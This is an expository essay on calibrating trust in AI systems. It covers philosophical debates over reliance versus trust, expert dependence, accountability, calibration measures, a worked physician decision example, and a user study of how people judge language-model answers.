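# Calibrating trust in AI systems and automated procedures, and why transparency matters for it

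## Depending on sources whose reasons one cannot check

Calibrating trust in an AI system means trusting it only as much as its reliability at a given task warrants. The problem arises when people form beliefs from the output of a machine or automated procedure whose workings they cannot inspect, which is now common. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that many people now treat generative AI tools, which produce text or other material on request, as authorities when the tools summarise patient consultations, write code or assess job applications. Trust calibration is studied in epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and the grounds for belief), psychology and computer science. Much of this research concerns transparency, which means that stated facts about a system, or about how it was made, operates or was tested, are available to a named audience.

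Suppose a physician runs a patient's scans and notes through her hospital's diagnostic system, and it returns a diagnosis. She knows the system is usually right, because the hospital has compared its past diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. She does not know why it returned this diagnosis, and neither the system nor anyone at the hospital can show her. She has to decide whether to believe it, and the patient's treatment depends on her decision.

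Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who receives a prediction of a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer from an AI system that is reliable but opaque, meaning that he cannot follow how it arrived at the figure. They argue that even with good evidence of the system's reliability, the doctor does not come to know that the prediction is correct, because the stakes are high, the system might be malfunctioning, and he cannot check the particular output. Someone who thinks a good record is enough for knowledge will reject that conclusion. A doctor's position is harder still when her own judgement differs from the system's, a situation that Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, single out as particularly thorny. If she always defers to the system, her training contributes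 nothing to the decision, but if she follows it only when it agrees with her, it contributes little beyond reassurance.

### Epistemic dependence

Her predicament is much older than AI. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburetor, and that his irregular heartbeat has the cause his doctors name. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it becomes available only after long training.

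A person is epistemically dependent when their belief rests on evidence that other people hold. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, where p is any proposition for which evidence exists. A has done the inquiry and has the evidence, which B does not. Hardwig concludes that B's belief in p is rational.

On Hardwig's account, B has evidence that A knows what he is talking about, but this is not evidence for p. Hardwig gives two reasons for the distinction. First, the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. Second, a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has ordinary evidence, because nobody can establish a truth just by finding out what other people believe about it. One could object that an expert's word is at least some evidence for what the expert asserts. Hardwig accepts that this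 dispute depends on delicate questions about the concept of evidence, and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

B may not have done the inquiry, may never be able to do it, and may be unable to judge A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig reports a losing struggle with freshman calculus and suspects that he could never obtain the evidence for his belief in relativity. He holds that B can be rational even when all of this is true. His main argument is that otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture's knowledge grew. This is a good argument that some dependence this deep must be rational, but it doesn't help us pick out which.

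Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more, after which separate groups measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. One of the authors told him that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and many of those who signed the paper would not know how a given number in it had come about. According to Hardwig, either a person can know something "vicariously", without holding the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and to none of its members. The physician is in the same position as these authors, since she is an expert to her patient but a layperson with respect to the machine.

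Hardwig goes further and holds that where expert opinion exists, a rational layperson should usually let the expert's word settle the matter rather than make up his own mind. The layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. Hardwig accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. When experts disagree and cannot be ranked, the layperson should suspend judgement if he can.

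This all assumes that the layperson can find an expert to defer to, which is the weakest part of Hardwig's account. He concedes that the right questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and that a patient who suspects his doctor is incompetent would generally need to know what doctors know to be sure. The patient can, however, ask other doctors. The formula then includes a third person, C, who is better placed than B to judge whether A's reasons for p are good. This improves B's position, but he now depends on C as well. Hardwig adds that even a layperson who ends up with a lesser expert will do better than by relying on himself. That holds only if the people he might pick know more than he does, which he cannot easily check.

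### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on a source is to act or believe something on the assumption that the source will perform as expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* quotes Richard Holton as saying that relying on something means planning on its happening, and one can plan on something while having doubts about it. People rely in this sense on many things they would not ordinarily say they trust. Examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* include the weather and the chair one is sitting on.

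Trust is reliance plus a further element, and philosophers disagree about what that element is. Annette Baier took it to be an expectation of goodwill. Katherine Hawley takes it to be a commitment by the person trusted. Her example is a colleague who habitually brings too much lunch to work. Someone who lives off the leftovers relies on the colleague. If the two have agreed to eat together, this starts to look like trust, and a day without food calls for an apology. On another view, the element is a readiness to stop checking. Philosophers also dispute whether a machine can supply any of these, and so whether the physician can trust the system or only rely on it.

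A source's trustworthiness consists of the properties that make trusting it appropriate, whether or not anyone does. In a person, these include at least competence at the task and willingness to do it. Most trust is specific to a task and takes the form "A trusts B to do X". A physician may trust a radiologist to read a scan but have no view about whether the radiologist can be trusted to manage a budget.

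Reliance, trust and trustworthiness do not always occur together. A shopkeeper who keeps a camera on the till relies on his cashier without trusting her, and a confidence trickster relies on the goodwill of a victim he does not trust at all. Patients may fully trust a fraud with forged diplomas and a good manner, though he has none of the properties that would make their trust appropriate. An honest and competent doctor whose patients dismiss her because of her accent is trustworthy, though nobody trusts her or relies on her. A well-tested diagnostic system that the staff leave switched off is in a similar position. The definitions rule out only one combination, which is trusting a source with a task without relying on it for that task.

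If the fraud's diplomas looked genuine and the neighbours spoke well of him, his patients' trust was rational. Hardwig grants that phony claims to expertise will sometimes mislead even a careful layperson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when its object is in fact trustworthy. The physician can aim directly only at justified trust. She can collect good evidence about the system and weigh it sensibly, but whether her trust is well-grounded then depends on the system. The distinction also explains why more trust is not a sensible goal in itself, since a hospital can persuade its staff to trust a poor system without improving it.

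### In what sense an AI system is an epistemic agent

Hardwig's A is a person who has conducted an inquiry and believes its result. It is not obvious that an AI system does either. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Marchal, Chan and colleagues, focuses on what such systems do. It defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes the epistemic environment around it. Epistemic goals are aims concerning knowledge, understanding and truth, such as acquiring information and avoiding error. One example would be a system that searches the medical literature on its own initiative, decides which studies to believe and writes the summary that doctors read.

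Marchal and colleagues deliberately keep their definition minimal. They distinguish a narrow sense of epistemic agency, in which an agent reflects on and revises its own beliefs, from a broad sense, in which it changes what others know or how they weigh evidence. They acknowledge that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions, but they leave the question open because they think what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people and other agents.

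The definition requires considerable autonomy, though, and the physician's system may or may not have it. A program that only labels the scans it is given is not pursuing a goal. A system that reads the patient's record, looks up comparable cases and queries other software before it produces a diagnosis comes much closer to meeting the definition. A physician who relies on this second kind of system also depends on the sources it uses, some of which may be AI systems too, so Hardwig's chain gains several links that she cannot see. AI systems may also appear elsewhere in the chain. Marchal and colleagues imagine a patient using one to translate a doctor's jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. The system would then be C, the source consulted about another source.

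### How such a source differs from a human expert

Some philosophers have argued that people should trust an AI system as a layperson trusts a human expert, since the reasoning of both is hidden from the person who depends on it. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*, rejects the analogy and denies that this shared opacity justifies the same blind trust in both. In a related talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to the habit of describing artificial systems as "issuing diagnoses", an objection that applies to the physician example in this report. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) likewise denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is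 an expert. They also suggest that such a system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

The physician does not need to decide which label applies. Her decision depends on whether the ways laypeople check experts still work when the source is a machine, and several of them work badly.

Physicians train together, read one another's work and refer patients to one another, so when Hardwig wants a cardiologist, he can ask other local physicians, who have some idea which of their colleagues are good. He also thinks that bias or bad faith matters less among peers, because they can test an argument on its merits and will catch the offender. A diagnostic system has no colleagues who can vouch for it and no licence to lose. Questions about motive still apply to the company that sells the system and to whoever published its performance figures.

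An AI system's errors can also spread further than a single physician's. European researchers writing in the journal *Bioethics*, quoted in the trade publication HealthExec, point out that in ordinary medicine each physician decides individually, which limits the impact of mistakes. One system installed in a thousand hospitals will tend to make the same mistake about every patient of a given kind, and a model behind a popular chatbot can repeat one across millions of conversations. This makes a second opinion less useful, because a physician's colleague may give the same answer only because both use the same system, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Switching to a rival product may not help much either. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents built from overlapping data and for similar objectives could converge on the same ways of framing problems and evaluating evidence. However,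 a developer can correct a shared error everywhere at once after someone finds it, which nobody can do for the habits of a thousand doctors.

A surgeon's skill changes slowly, and a patient can see when a different surgeon takes over. But a vendor can replace the model in an AI system overnight without changing the system's name or screen. The new version may well be better on average and still be worse at the one condition the physician treats most. Her evidence that the system is usually right came from the old version, and unless somebody tells her about the change, she has no reason to suspect that the evidence no longer applies.

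Marchal and colleagues observe that current language models are persuasive partly because their answers sound coherent and authoritative even when the models are hallucinating, or stating falsehoods as fact. Plenty of human experts are also confident and wrong, but people who are out of their depth often hesitate or contradict themselves, and laypeople listen for such signs when they try to spot a quack. A scanner that returns only a label gives no such signs, and a language model can answer every question with the same polish, whether or not the answer is true.

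The chain in Hardwig's formula ends with a person who holds the evidence for p. In the physician's case there may be no such person. The engineers know how they built the system and the hospital's staff know how often it has been right, but none of them knows why it returned this diagnosis for this patient. Any reasons the physician has for believing the diagnosis must therefore be about the process that produced it, and she will get most of them from the vendor, the hospital, a regulator or an outside inspector. What must a user learn about such a process, and from whom, before it is reasonable to trust it?

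## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers hold that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, however well it performs. They argue that trusting a source means depending on something that could betray you, because it bears you goodwill or has made you a commitment, and that an AI system has no goodwill and makes no commitments. On this view, a physician who follows her hospital's diagnostic system relies on it much as she relies on the lift to the ward, and she is speaking loosely when she says she trusts it.

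Ryan argued in 2020 that AI systems can be relied on but not trusted, and Durán and Pozzi (2025) summarize his reasoning in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. He considers three kinds of theories of trust. Affective theories require the trustee to care about the person who trusts. Normative theories require that the trustee ought to do the task and could be blamed for failing. Rational-choice theories require only a calculation that the trustee will probably do the task. A machine can meet only the rational-choice requirement, and Ryan thinks this is just reliance, because it doesn't distinguish feeling betrayed from feeling let down. He recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or dropping the term.

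Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, states the rational-choice theory precisely. Let m be the user's estimate of the probability that a system will do what she needs, and let n be the lowest probability at which she would risk using it. She trusts the system to degree m when m ≥ n and she is willing to use it on that basis. A physician who estimates m at 0.95 and is willing to use her system whenever m is at least 0.9 therefore trusts it. The definition leaves out motives and obligations, so she could trust a lift in the same sense.

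### Whether trust requires someone who could betray it

The main evidence for this premise is how people react when things go wrong. Hawley's example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a shelf that gives way under a vase. The owner may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. A shelf has neither the goodwill that Baier requires for trust nor the commitment that Hawley requires. Hawley's requirement is easier to meet, because a colleague who dislikes the physician can still keep his promises to her.

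Jones (1996) agreed with Baier about goodwill and inferred that people can trust only things that have wills. She understood wills broadly enough to include those of firms and government bodies. She also wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which excludes machinery but leaves room for an artificial agent with a will of its own. On her view, then, whether people can trust an AI system depends on what the system is like as well as on the nature of trust.

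Nguyen (2022) rejects the premise. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) explains that Nguyen takes trust to be reliance with an unquestioning attitude. Someone has this attitude when she is disposed to accept immediately that a thing will do its job and to brush aside questions about whether it will. A climber can have this attitude toward a rope, and everybody has it toward the ground. Nguyen thinks it matters because people can get very little done if they keep questioning every tool and helper. By taking some of them for granted, we make them part of our own ability to act.

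The two views disagree about people as well as ropes. The citizens of Königsberg supposedly relied on Immanuel Kant's daily walk because he took it so punctually. Baier's followers use the case to show that one can rely on a person without trusting him, because Kant had promised the townspeople nothing. On Nguyen's view, the citizens did trust Kant once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. That seems wrong to many people. Gordon (2022) describes cases that raise the opposite problem for Nguyen's view, in which someone seems to trust another person while still monitoring him.

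Viehoff defends views like Nguyen's against the objection that broken trust involves betrayal. When a student he trusted to attend misses an online office hour, he feels slightly annoyed, but far from betrayed. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert, however, feels more than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that the common element in broken trust is surprise, a sudden reversal of what one had taken for granted, which objects can cause too. The violinist is a good example, but surprise does not seem enough to replace betrayal entirely. A patient who learns that her doctor took money to prescribe a drug has a complaint against him, even if she had half suspected him all along.

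Faulkner's distinction between two senses of trust, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, fits these cases better than either view alone. In predictive trust, we rely on the trustee and believe it will come through, and if it fails, only disappointment is warranted. In affective trust, we also expect that the trustee ought to come through and will do so for that reason, and this kind of trust can be betrayed. The premise holds only for affective trust. Ryan would object that predictive trust is mere reliance, but that disagreement is largely about which attitudes should be called trust.

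### Whether AI systems have goodwill or commitments

As far as anyone can tell, a diagnostic system has no motives or feelings towards the physician. It is also unaware that she is counting on it, so her reliance cannot make it take more care. Several philosophers have nonetheless tried to find in AI systems some weaker version of what trust requires.

Starke and colleagues (2022) ascribe a minimal kind of agency to AI systems. Durán and Pozzi report the group's analogy with the Berlin key, which its owner cannot remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key is designed to make people lock up, it is an agent in a weak sense, and Starke and colleagues think an AI system can be one too. They add that a system with discriminatory effects gives people less reason to trust its "intentions", again in a weak sense. But this kind of agency is too easy to attribute, since even a key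 has it and nobody holds a key responsible for a burglary. Durán and Pozzi doubt that minimal agency can support the expectations that come with trust.

Chen appeals instead to intentionality, a mental state's property of being about something. He argues that AI systems have derived intentionality, which comes from the people who design and use them. A chess program's internal states are about chess because people built it to play chess. He anticipates the objection that derived intentionality is irrelevant to trust, and the objection has some force. A street map is about a city in the same derived way, but an inaccurate map does not betray the person who follows it.

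Chen also argues that people are more likely to feel betrayed by AI systems the more vulnerable they are to the systems' failures. That may well be true, but people can feel betrayed when nobody has betrayed them. Chen grants that vulnerability is not enough, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them. He also proposes that engineers aim for trust-responsiveness, "a disposition to prove reliable under the trust of others". They might do this through the reward function, the signal from which some systems learn what to do. A system that took more care when someone depended on it would have something that at least works like a good colleague's responsiveness. Users would still need evidence that it behaved this way, and it is an open question whether this would amount to goodwill.

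A chatbot can produce the words of a commitment, such as "I'll double-check that for you", which would create an obligation if a colleague said them. If the chatbot checks nothing, the user can complain to the company that runs it, but the chatbot itself can't make amends.

Nickel's 2022 account allows for this kind of complaint. On his view, a user trusts a system when she gives it discretion over something that matters to her, and expects both that it will work and that it ought to. Suppose the physician lets a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She can reasonably say that it ought to get this right, because that is its purpose. But its designers and developers are the ones obliged to make it work, and Nickel describes her as trusting them through the system. Durán and Pozzi object that this may just be trust in the developers. Either way, the system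 itself has no commitments, just as a clock that ought to keep time doesn't owe this to anyone.

The argument that AI systems lack goodwill and commitment looks sound for the systems now in use. Users can have predictive trust in these systems, but affective trust only in the people responsible for them.

### Ways around the dispute

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) say that a user has simple trust in a system when she is willing to rely on it for an action that serves some goal, and plans to do so without seeking or processing further information about whether it can do the job well enough. This definition doesn't mention the trustee's character. A physician, for example, may at first compare a system's diagnoses with her own, and she begins to have simple trust in it when enough good results lead her to stop checking. If she also judges the system trustworthy, Ferrario and colleagues call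 her attitude paradigmatic trust.

Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should become trust when monitoring stops, since people rely on plenty of things that they never monitor. Baier did think that scrutiny can destroy trust. If a man trusts a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows her car, he no longer seems to trust her. But some precautions are compatible with trust, and parents who lend a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager. "Reliance without monitoring" is therefore doubtful as a definition of trust, though it does identify a decision that every user of an AI system has to make, which is whether to monitor it. But simple trust, as this kind of reliance is called, is a fact about the user, and a careless physician who never checked anything would have it too.

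Sutrop (2019) holds that talk of trusting AI is really about trusting the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. People have long thought about engineering in this way. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes how users trust an engineer through the technology, usually without ever meeting the engineer. When a bridge under construction at Quebec collapsed in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, people largely blamed Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, and the disaster shook confidence in his whole profession. After more recent failures, such as Volkswagen's emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people also distrusted companies and government regulators. Nickel attributes the change partly to states, large firms and auditors taking over responsibility for technological risk. A user who wants to trust the people behind an AI system may therefore find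 that there are many of them, each responsible for a part. Durán and Pozzi add that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do, which makes it harder to treat each failure as a breach of trust on their part.

Viehoff asks which concept of trust would be best for people to have. He tests the rival views against four things a concept of trust should do: distinguish trust from reliance, explain why people act and cooperate as they do, make sense of their emotional reactions, and account for distrust. Neither side does better overall. He thinks it would not matter which concept people chose if everyone used the same one and knew what it implied.

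People may confuse trust with reliance. Ryan and Al worry that someone who learns to call an AI system trustworthy will also treat it as responsible for what it does, which would benefit the company that sells it. Viehoff replies that banning the word "trust" would also rule out "distrust". People could then only decline to rely on a system, even one that a large company had more or less forced on them, and he thinks they need to be able to regard such a system with suspicion and resentment. Chen has some sympathy for making distrust the default where AI systems worsen existing injustice, citing software that judges have used to predict reoffending, which showed bias against marginalised groups. Viehoff admits that his argument depends partly on how people would actually behave. They may also lose less than he suggests, because they can already distrust the company and say so.

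Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that AI does not need to be morally trustworthy and that communicating its reliability is enough. This position is attractive for the physician, because if she knows how often the system is right about cases like the one in front of her, it is hard to see what goodwill would add to her estimate that the diagnosis is correct. But reliability does not settle every question about use. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly distinguished criminals from non-criminals in photographs of faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. A judge who sentenced people on that basis would violate their right to due process even if the figure were right. The example shows that the judge needs a reason to think the system should be doing this job at all. It does not show that he needs a machine he can trust morally, since goodwill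 in the network would not help the defendants either.

### Accountability in AI-based science

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that reliability is not enough for science to treat an AI system like any other instrument, at least if a widely held view about scientific collaboration is true. On this view, scientists must trust one another morally because they depend on one another in the way Hardwig described. They trust their colleagues not to fabricate data, cut corners or steal ideas, and to make acceptable value judgements, for example about how many false alarms are worth tolerating to avoid one missed tumour. Peer review and other controls reduce the need for trust but do not remove it, because scientists must also trust reviewers to be honest.

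Scientific instruments used to fit the accepted view of trust. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can use it responsibly because somebody else understands it, answers for it and deserves her trust. In depending on the microscope, she depends on that person. But many AI systems are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including their developers, so when a scientist relies on their output, nobody can take fully informed responsibility for how it was produced or for the value judgements it reflects. Koskinen concludes that either the accepted view of trust or the current use of AI in science needs rethinking.

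Koskinen considers several replies. Computational reliabilists say that evidence of a system's reliability is enough to justify relying on it, but she objects that they leave out responsibility. Another reply treats the scientist and the system as one extended agent, with the human part responsible for the whole. Palermos and Pritchard allow this if the human can notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen points out that a scientist would notice an image classifier labelling a seagull as a toaster but could easily miss a subtler mistake. Clark drops the requirement to monitor, arguing that people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science is stricter than everyday life, since historians, for instance, do not accept recollections without question.

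Writing about automated decisions in general, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics demand more transparency from machines than any human decision-maker could provide. Koskinen thinks this comparison fails in science. A chemist may not know how an idea came to her, but she has to defend it with evidence that others can examine. If the output of an opaque system is itself the evidence, there may be no separate justification to examine. Koskinen agrees with Duede (2023) that scientists can safely use such systems to suggest hypotheses which they then test by other means. This avoids the problem in much AI-based science, but not in research that uses a classifier's labels as its data.

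Even there, Koskinen may be asking too much of the person who answers for an instrument. Someone who can't follow a classifier's computations can still take responsibility for how it was tested, what it was tested on and which errors the team decided to accept. This would not meet all of her demands, since training may have built in value judgements that nobody made deliberately and no test was designed to find. But it would give other scientists someone they could question, and who could betray their trust by falsifying the tests.

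### What changes for the user

The dispute matters in practice for deciding who answers for an error. If the physician's system misses a tumour, she cannot hold it to account, and Bryson (2018) warned that companies would try to escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their software. Before relying on the system, the physician should find out which errors the vendor will answer for, which the hospital will, and which she will. She may trust these people and organisations in the full sense, which includes the possibility that they let her down.

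Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on affects when a user is justified in no longer checking its work. With a good colleague, she can stop checking partly because he knows she is counting on him and will tell her if a task is beyond his ability. She has no such reason with a system that lacks goodwill and commitments. She is justified in stopping only if the system has a good record and someone else is still watching for faults and will warn her about them.

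Whether the physician trusts the system or only relies on it, she has to know how often it has been right about patients like hers. Durán and Pozzi observe that everyone who defends trust in AI accepts that the system must be reliable in some sense, and those who allow only reliance can hardly require less. Even Nguyen's climber would be foolish to stop thinking about a rope that nobody had inspected.

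## What it means for trust to be calibrated

Much of the vocabulary for describing how well trust matches reliability comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals in an uncertain situation that leaves her vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always follow from trust, since an operator may trust an autopilot but not have time to switch it on.

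### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A person overtrusts a system when their trust exceeds what the system can do. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A person undertrusts a system when their trust falls short of what it can do. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They call this "distrust", but *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) uses "undertrust", which is clearer because a person can underrate a system without being suspicious of it. Undertrust can also do harm, for instance when doctors ignore a reliable warning and miss a disease.

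Someone can be wary of machines in general and still have poorly calibrated trust. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, though they say this needs more research.

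Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in reliability. If a physician trusts a system that is right 70 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 99 per cent of the time, the physician's trust has poor resolution.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trusting some functions of a system more than others, as when a physician trusts her system to find fractures but not tumours. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system or the situation changes. If the physician's trust has high temporal specificity, she will trust the system less on a day when the scanner is producing blurred images.

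Functional specificity may be especially hard to achieve with language models. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people generalize from one ability to another. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar may assume that the friend also builds good sentences, and the researchers wanted to show that people form beliefs about language models in the same way. Such guesses work fairly well for people, whose abilities tend to go together. A language model's abilities need not follow the same pattern, so a user who has seen it write an excellent referral letter has learned little about its arithmetic.

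### Three meanings of "calibration"

Researchers use the word "calibration" for three different relationships. One is between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, and a diagnostic system is calibrated if 70 per cent of the diagnoses it marks as 70 per cent likely are correct.

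Calibration can also describe how closely a user's confidence in a system matches the system's accuracy. A physician may ignore or misunderstand the confidence score a system displays, so her own confidence can be badly calibrated even when the score is well calibrated. Her confidence can also be well calibrated when the system displays no score, if she has seen enough of its results.

Finally, calibrated reliance concerns what the user does. A physician may judge correctly that her system is often wrong about a certain disease and follow it anyway, because overruling it means filling in a form. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that reliance should come first in thinking about how people use AI. He says researchers can judge whether reliance on a decision aid is appropriate by how well the person and the system perform together.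 He adds that calibrated reliance should result from the properties that make the system worth relying on. A physician who trusts a system for its modern-looking screen might happen to trust it the right amount, but she would trust a worse system with the same screen just as much.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone decide which answers to accept. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. Its score lacks what they call discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They note that cognitive scientists call the analogous property in people resolution.

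### When to rely without checking

The physician also needs a way to turn an estimate of reliability into a decision. Let p be the probability that an output is correct. If she relies on the output, she gains G when it is correct and loses L when it is wrong, so the expected value of relying is pG − (1 − p)L. If ignoring the output is worth 0, she should rely on it when this value is positive, which is when

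p > L/(G + L).

If an error does as much harm as a correct output does good, a user should rely on any output that is more likely right than wrong. If an error does nine times as much harm, the output must be more than 90 per cent likely to be correct. This threshold gives a value for n in Chen's definition of trust, where n is the lowest probability at which a user would risk using a system.

Suppose that G is 1 and L is 9, which makes the threshold 0.9. The system is right in 98 per cent of common cases, which make up 80 per cent of the physician's work, and in 68 per cent of rare ones. Overall, it is right in 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.92 of cases. A physician who knows only this average will rely on every output, because 0.92 is above the threshold. On average, she then gains 0.92 and loses 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 per case, a net gain of 0.20. If she relied on the system in common cases and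 ignored it in rare ones, her net gain would be 0.64.

She may also be able to check an output before acting on it, perhaps by ordering another test. Assume that a check exposes every error, which makes an error worth 0 instead of −9, but subtracts 0.5 from the value of each case she checks. A rare case that she checks is then worth 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average, so checking the rare cases is worthwhile.

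| What the physician does | Value per common case | Value per rare case | Average per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relies on every output | 0.80 | −2.20 | 0.20 |
| Checks every output | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Relies on common cases, ignores the output in rare ones | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Relies on common cases, checks rare ones | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Trust that matches a system's average reliability can therefore still be misplaced. The physician is correct that the system is right 92 per cent of the time, but she trusts it slightly too little in common cases and far too much in rare ones. She needs better resolution, which requires separate figures for the two kinds of case, and a more accurate average would not provide it.

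An average also depends on who the patients are. If the system were moved unchanged to a specialist hospital where half the cases were rare, it would be right only 83 per cent of the time, and relying on every output would lose 0.70 per case.

The option of checking raises the standard for relying on an output without a check. If checking imposes a burden c, it is better than relying blindly when the average loss it prevents, (1 − p)L, is greater than c, and better than ignoring the output when pG is greater than c. The physician should therefore check when p lies between c/G and 1 − c/L, or between 0.5 and about 0.94 in her case. If c were above 0.9, checking would never be worthwhile for her, and the original threshold would apply. Ferrario similarly treats monitoring as a resource that users invest, and he regards reliance as more efficient when users get good results with less monitoring.

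These figures are for a perfect check. In the example, checking rare cases is better than ignoring the output only if the check catches at least 15 of every 16 errors, because each missed error still adds a loss of 9. A tired colleague taking a quick look at the scan would probably not catch that many.

The rule also sets the value of ignoring the output at zero, but a physician who ignores it still has to act on her own judgement. If that judgement is worth v per case, the threshold becomes (L + v)/(G + L). It rises to 0.95 for a specialist whose judgement is worth 0.5, and falls to 0.8 for a doctor who would do harm by guessing, with v at −1. Two users who agree about how reliable a system is can therefore be right to treat it differently.

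### What language models know and what people think they know

Users of language models often have no reliability figures and have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people do this. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 and used models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

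The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users do not normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

They measured calibration by sorting the judgements into bins by confidence. In each bin they took the difference between average confidence and accuracy, then averaged these differences across bins, giving more weight to bins with more judgements. The result is the expected calibration error, which is 0 when calibration is perfect. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance,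 and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, wording matched to the model's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
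| | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Some of this may come from the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 63 per cent of the trivia questions that participants saw, compared with 85 per cent of the larger sample from which they came. But the selection affected accuracy much less on the multiple-choice questions, where the overestimation was greatest, so it probably does not explain most of the effect.

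A second experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People had more confidence in answers when the explanation began with "I am sure" than with "I am not sure", as one would hope. But they also had more confidence when the explanation was longer (for GPT-3.5, a median of 115 words rather than 34), even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who takes length as a sign of care will trust a wordy system too much.

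The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues obtained them by keeping only the judgements from the second experiment where the wording happened to match. No participant saw a full set of matched explanations. They also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be in practice. For GPT-3.5, however, the average over all the boundaries they tried was still better than the result for ordinary explanations.

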